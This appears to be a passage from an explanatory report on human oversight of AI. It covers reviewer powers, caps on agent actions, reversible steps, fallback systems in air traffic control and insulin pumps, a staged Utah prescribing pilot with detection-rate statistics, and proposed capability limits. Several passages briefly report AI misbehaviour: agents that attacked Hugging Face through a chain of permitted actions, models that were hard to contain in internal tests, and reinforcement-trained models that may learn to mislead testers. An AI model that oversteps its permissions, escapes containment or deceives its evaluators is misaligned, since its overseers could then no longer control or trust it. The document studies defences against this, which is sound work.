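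The reviewer's powers matter too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes between taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and working with it to get better results than either would alone. Vaccaro and her colleagues showed that the last of these is hard to achieve. Someone who only has to take over after a failure doesn't need to be better than the system when it is working normally. An organisation could therefore let a reviewer delay a decision or refer it to someone else, but not replace it with the reviewer's own, since an unnecessary delay usually does less harm than a wrong decision.

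### Limiting what the system can do

Organisations can also make intervention easier by limiting the system itself. A simple calculation shows where limits help:

largest loss = loss per action × actions per hour × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a company limits an AI agent to 40 customer refunds an hour, each of up to $50. If staff would notice a fault within eight hours, the company can lose at most $16,000. Halving any of these three numbers halves the maximum loss. Such limits also work against emerging risks because nobody has to know in advance what might go wrong.

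People have more time to intervene when an agent's actions can be reversed or delayed. An agent can move files to a folder that empties after 30 days instead of deleting them, or hold payments overnight before sending them. These delays also loosen the coupling between the agent and everything that depends on it. Some actions can't be reliably reversed, however. Once an agent has copied confidential data to another company's server, nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

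Reviewers can then concentrate on approving irreversible actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what an agent may do without asking. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and only 10 are irreversible, a reviewer who spends three minutes on each approval needs half an hour to check those 10, instead of ten hours to check all 200. Reviewers can also check related changes in one batch, which makes it easier to see their combined effect.

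A series of permitted actions can still be dangerous. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face started by leaving notes on a service they were allowed to use for software packages. A limit may also be stated but not enforced, as when Anthropic's model was told that it had no internet access while the connection was open. Somebody has to test limits by trying to get past them.

The stop mechanism also needs testing under realistic conditions. A test should measure how long the system takes to halt and check what state it leaves behind. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave two incomplete copies, and the staff who stopped it will need a way to finish or undo the move.

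### When nobody can oversee the system

Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be impossible for some AI systems, especially those with several agents working together, and suggest setting limits on such systems before anyone uses them. Their framework also includes examples from other fields, written by team members with relevant expertise. The examples describe how oversight should work and don't measure how well it does, but two of them show what people can fall back on.

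In air traffic control, a complete halt isn't safe because aircraft can't stop in the air. Gaube and colleagues explain that many organisations keep basic backup systems that do just enough for every aircraft to land safely as soon as possible. While these are in use, controllers follow different procedures and are harder to supervise. Afterwards, the organisation may restrict operations, have developers redesign the system and inform regulators.

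Falling back on simpler methods can keep a system safe when its computers fail, but it reduces capacity, as a British air traffic control failure showed on 28 August 2023. One unusual flight plan made both the main and the backup flight-planning computers shut down, another common-cause failure. Controllers could still see and direct aircraft, and those already in the air stayed safe. But staff had to enter flight plans by hand, so they could handle far fewer flights, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

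An automated insulin system for people with type 1 diabetes measures glucose through a sensor on the body and adjusts a pump, often while the user is asleep and can't oversee it. Lying on the sensor can make the reading falsely low. Alarms grow louder to wake the user, who can check the reading with a finger-prick test, change the dose or return the pump to manual control.

Switching off an insulin pump for long would be unsafe, because too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin can cause a seizure within hours. Many pumps therefore return to a steady, preset dose when the sensor fails. This controls glucose less precisely, but it is predictable and gives the user time to act.

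In both fields, the fallback is a simpler way of doing the same job, and it requires people who can still work without the automation. An organisation that hands its customer service to AI agents could similarly keep a basic service running with a small staff, but only if it keeps employing people who know how to do the work.

### Loosening oversight in stages

An organisation can also start with close oversight and relax it as evidence builds up. Utah began trying this in October 2026 with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of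 treatments that patients apply to the skin.

A fault that occurs in a share p of cases has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n cases, where n is 100 here. The same calculation is used for side effects in drug trials.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of seeing it in 100 cases | In 500 cases | In 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 39% | 95% |
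| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 26% |

The first stage would probably reveal a common fault but miss a rare one. Even if doctors found no faults in any of the 500 cases, the true rate could still be about 3 / 500, or 0.6 percent. At that rate, the system would make 300 faulty prescriptions if it later treated 50,000 patients. A weekly sample of 20 cases would add evidence slowly, since doctors would need almost three years to review 3,000.

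These figures assume that doctors recognise every fault they see. If they recognised only 70 percent, the chance of catching a 1-in-100 fault in the first 100 cases would fall from 63 to about 50 percent. Some harm appears weeks after the prescription, when the review is over. The early reviews would also be less informative if later patients differed from the first ones or the company updated the system.

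The plan still seems reasonable for acne creams. Most bad reactions are mild, though doctors avoid some of these treatments during pregnancy. The short list of treatments also limits the harm from any fault the reviews miss. Utah already lets another company's AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, where a mistake could be more serious. To be confident that a fault happens no more than once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 cases without finding one.

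A staged plan should also specify beforehand which findings would make the organisation return to having reviewers approve every case, and the organisation should keep enough reviewers available to do so. Otherwise it may discover a fault after it has lost the staff who could respond.

### Limiting capability itself

If AI systems become much more capable than their overseers, even good tools and narrow permissions may not be enough. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

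Such an agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The measure uses the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of those probabilities)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Calculating it takes little computation, and developers can follow it during training, before a model has done anything dangerous.

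Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan argued that perplexity is a poor measure because it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results and can make it much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. This could make oversight harder, because models trained by trial and error may learn to mislead their testers.

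Human performance is also a strange starting point for this measure. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than people at predicting the next word. Those models were already above human level by this measure, although they were much worse than people at most other things.

Even with a better measure of capability, a capability limit would miss some dangers. Wiener argued in 1960 that machines could escape control through speed alone, and Knight Capital's router did great damage without any intelligence. A capability limit would need to be combined with limits on speed and permissions. It would also need a way to check compliance, since any company that ignored it could gain an advantage.

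The proposal came at a time when many of the companies' employees no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026). Axios reported that some of those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. These are reported opinions, and outsiders can't examine the models.

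Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A faulty model could then reach fewer people and systems, but Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in an internal test.
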